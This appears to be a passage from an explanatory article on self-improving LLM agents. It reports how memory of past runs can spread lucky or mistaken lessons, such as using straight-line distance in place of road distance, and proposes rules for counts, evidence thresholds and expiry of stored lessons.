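Early luck can also make one run of an agent very different from the next. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ReasoningBank with GPT-5-mini on WebArena in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. With the tasks in their usual order, roughly from easy to hard, memory raised the success rate by 1.5 points, a gain that chance could explain (p = 0.23). When the researchers shuffled the tasks, memory lowered it by 4.5 points. They supplied the benchmark's own scores, so inflated self-grading can't explain the drop.

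Results also varied more between repeated runs when agents had memory. On one group of tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points. Across both memory methods and all three benchmarks, the variation increased in 17 of 24 comparisons.

One of the causes was a lucky success. When a map website failed to load, the agent estimated the distance between two places with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the Earth's surface and ignores roads. This occasionally produced the right answer, so the agent saved the method as a lesson. The earlier it saved the lesson, the more often it used the method later. The agent may have been misled because, unlike Nakayashiki's models, it had no log showing that the lucky choice was worse.

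Ye and colleagues then gave the note-writing model more information, including the scoring rules and any failed clicks. On one shuffled order, this raised the success rate from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% the agent achieved without memory.

### Rules for written memory

Designers should store counts beside each lesson. An agent that reads "Tool A failed once after 202 successes in 240 runs" in a later session can weigh the failure and add new results, which it can't do if the note only says "avoid tool A". The note should also record who or what judged the result, and whether the advice applies to the current run or to future ones. Counts alone may not be enough, since some of Nakayashiki's models still followed the lesson when the counts were in the log.

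An agent should also need repeated evidence before it writes a general rule. For example, it could recommend avoiding a tool only after the tool has failed in three of its last five uses. A tool that works 84% of the time would meet this condition by chance in about 3% of sets of five uses, while one whose success rate had fallen to 50% would meet it half the time. Three failed retries during one outage should not count as three failures. A single failure can still justify an immediate pause if repeating it would do serious harm.

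Comparing several attempts at a task before writing notes can help too. Ouyang and colleagues had an agent attempt each shopping task five times. It succeeded on 55.1% of tasks when it compared the attempts before writing its notes, and on 52.4% when it wrote notes from each attempt separately.

Lessons should expire unless new evidence supports them. Shinn and colleagues usually kept only the last one to three notes, mainly to save space in the prompt, and *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) uses the same three-note limit. This limit quickly removes lessons drawn from unlucky results, but it removes useful lessons just as fast. A better rule would set each lesson's expiry date by how quickly its subject changes. A warning about a server error might last a day, and a note about a website's layout several months. When a warning expires, the agent should try the tool again on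 a low-stakes task and update its counts.
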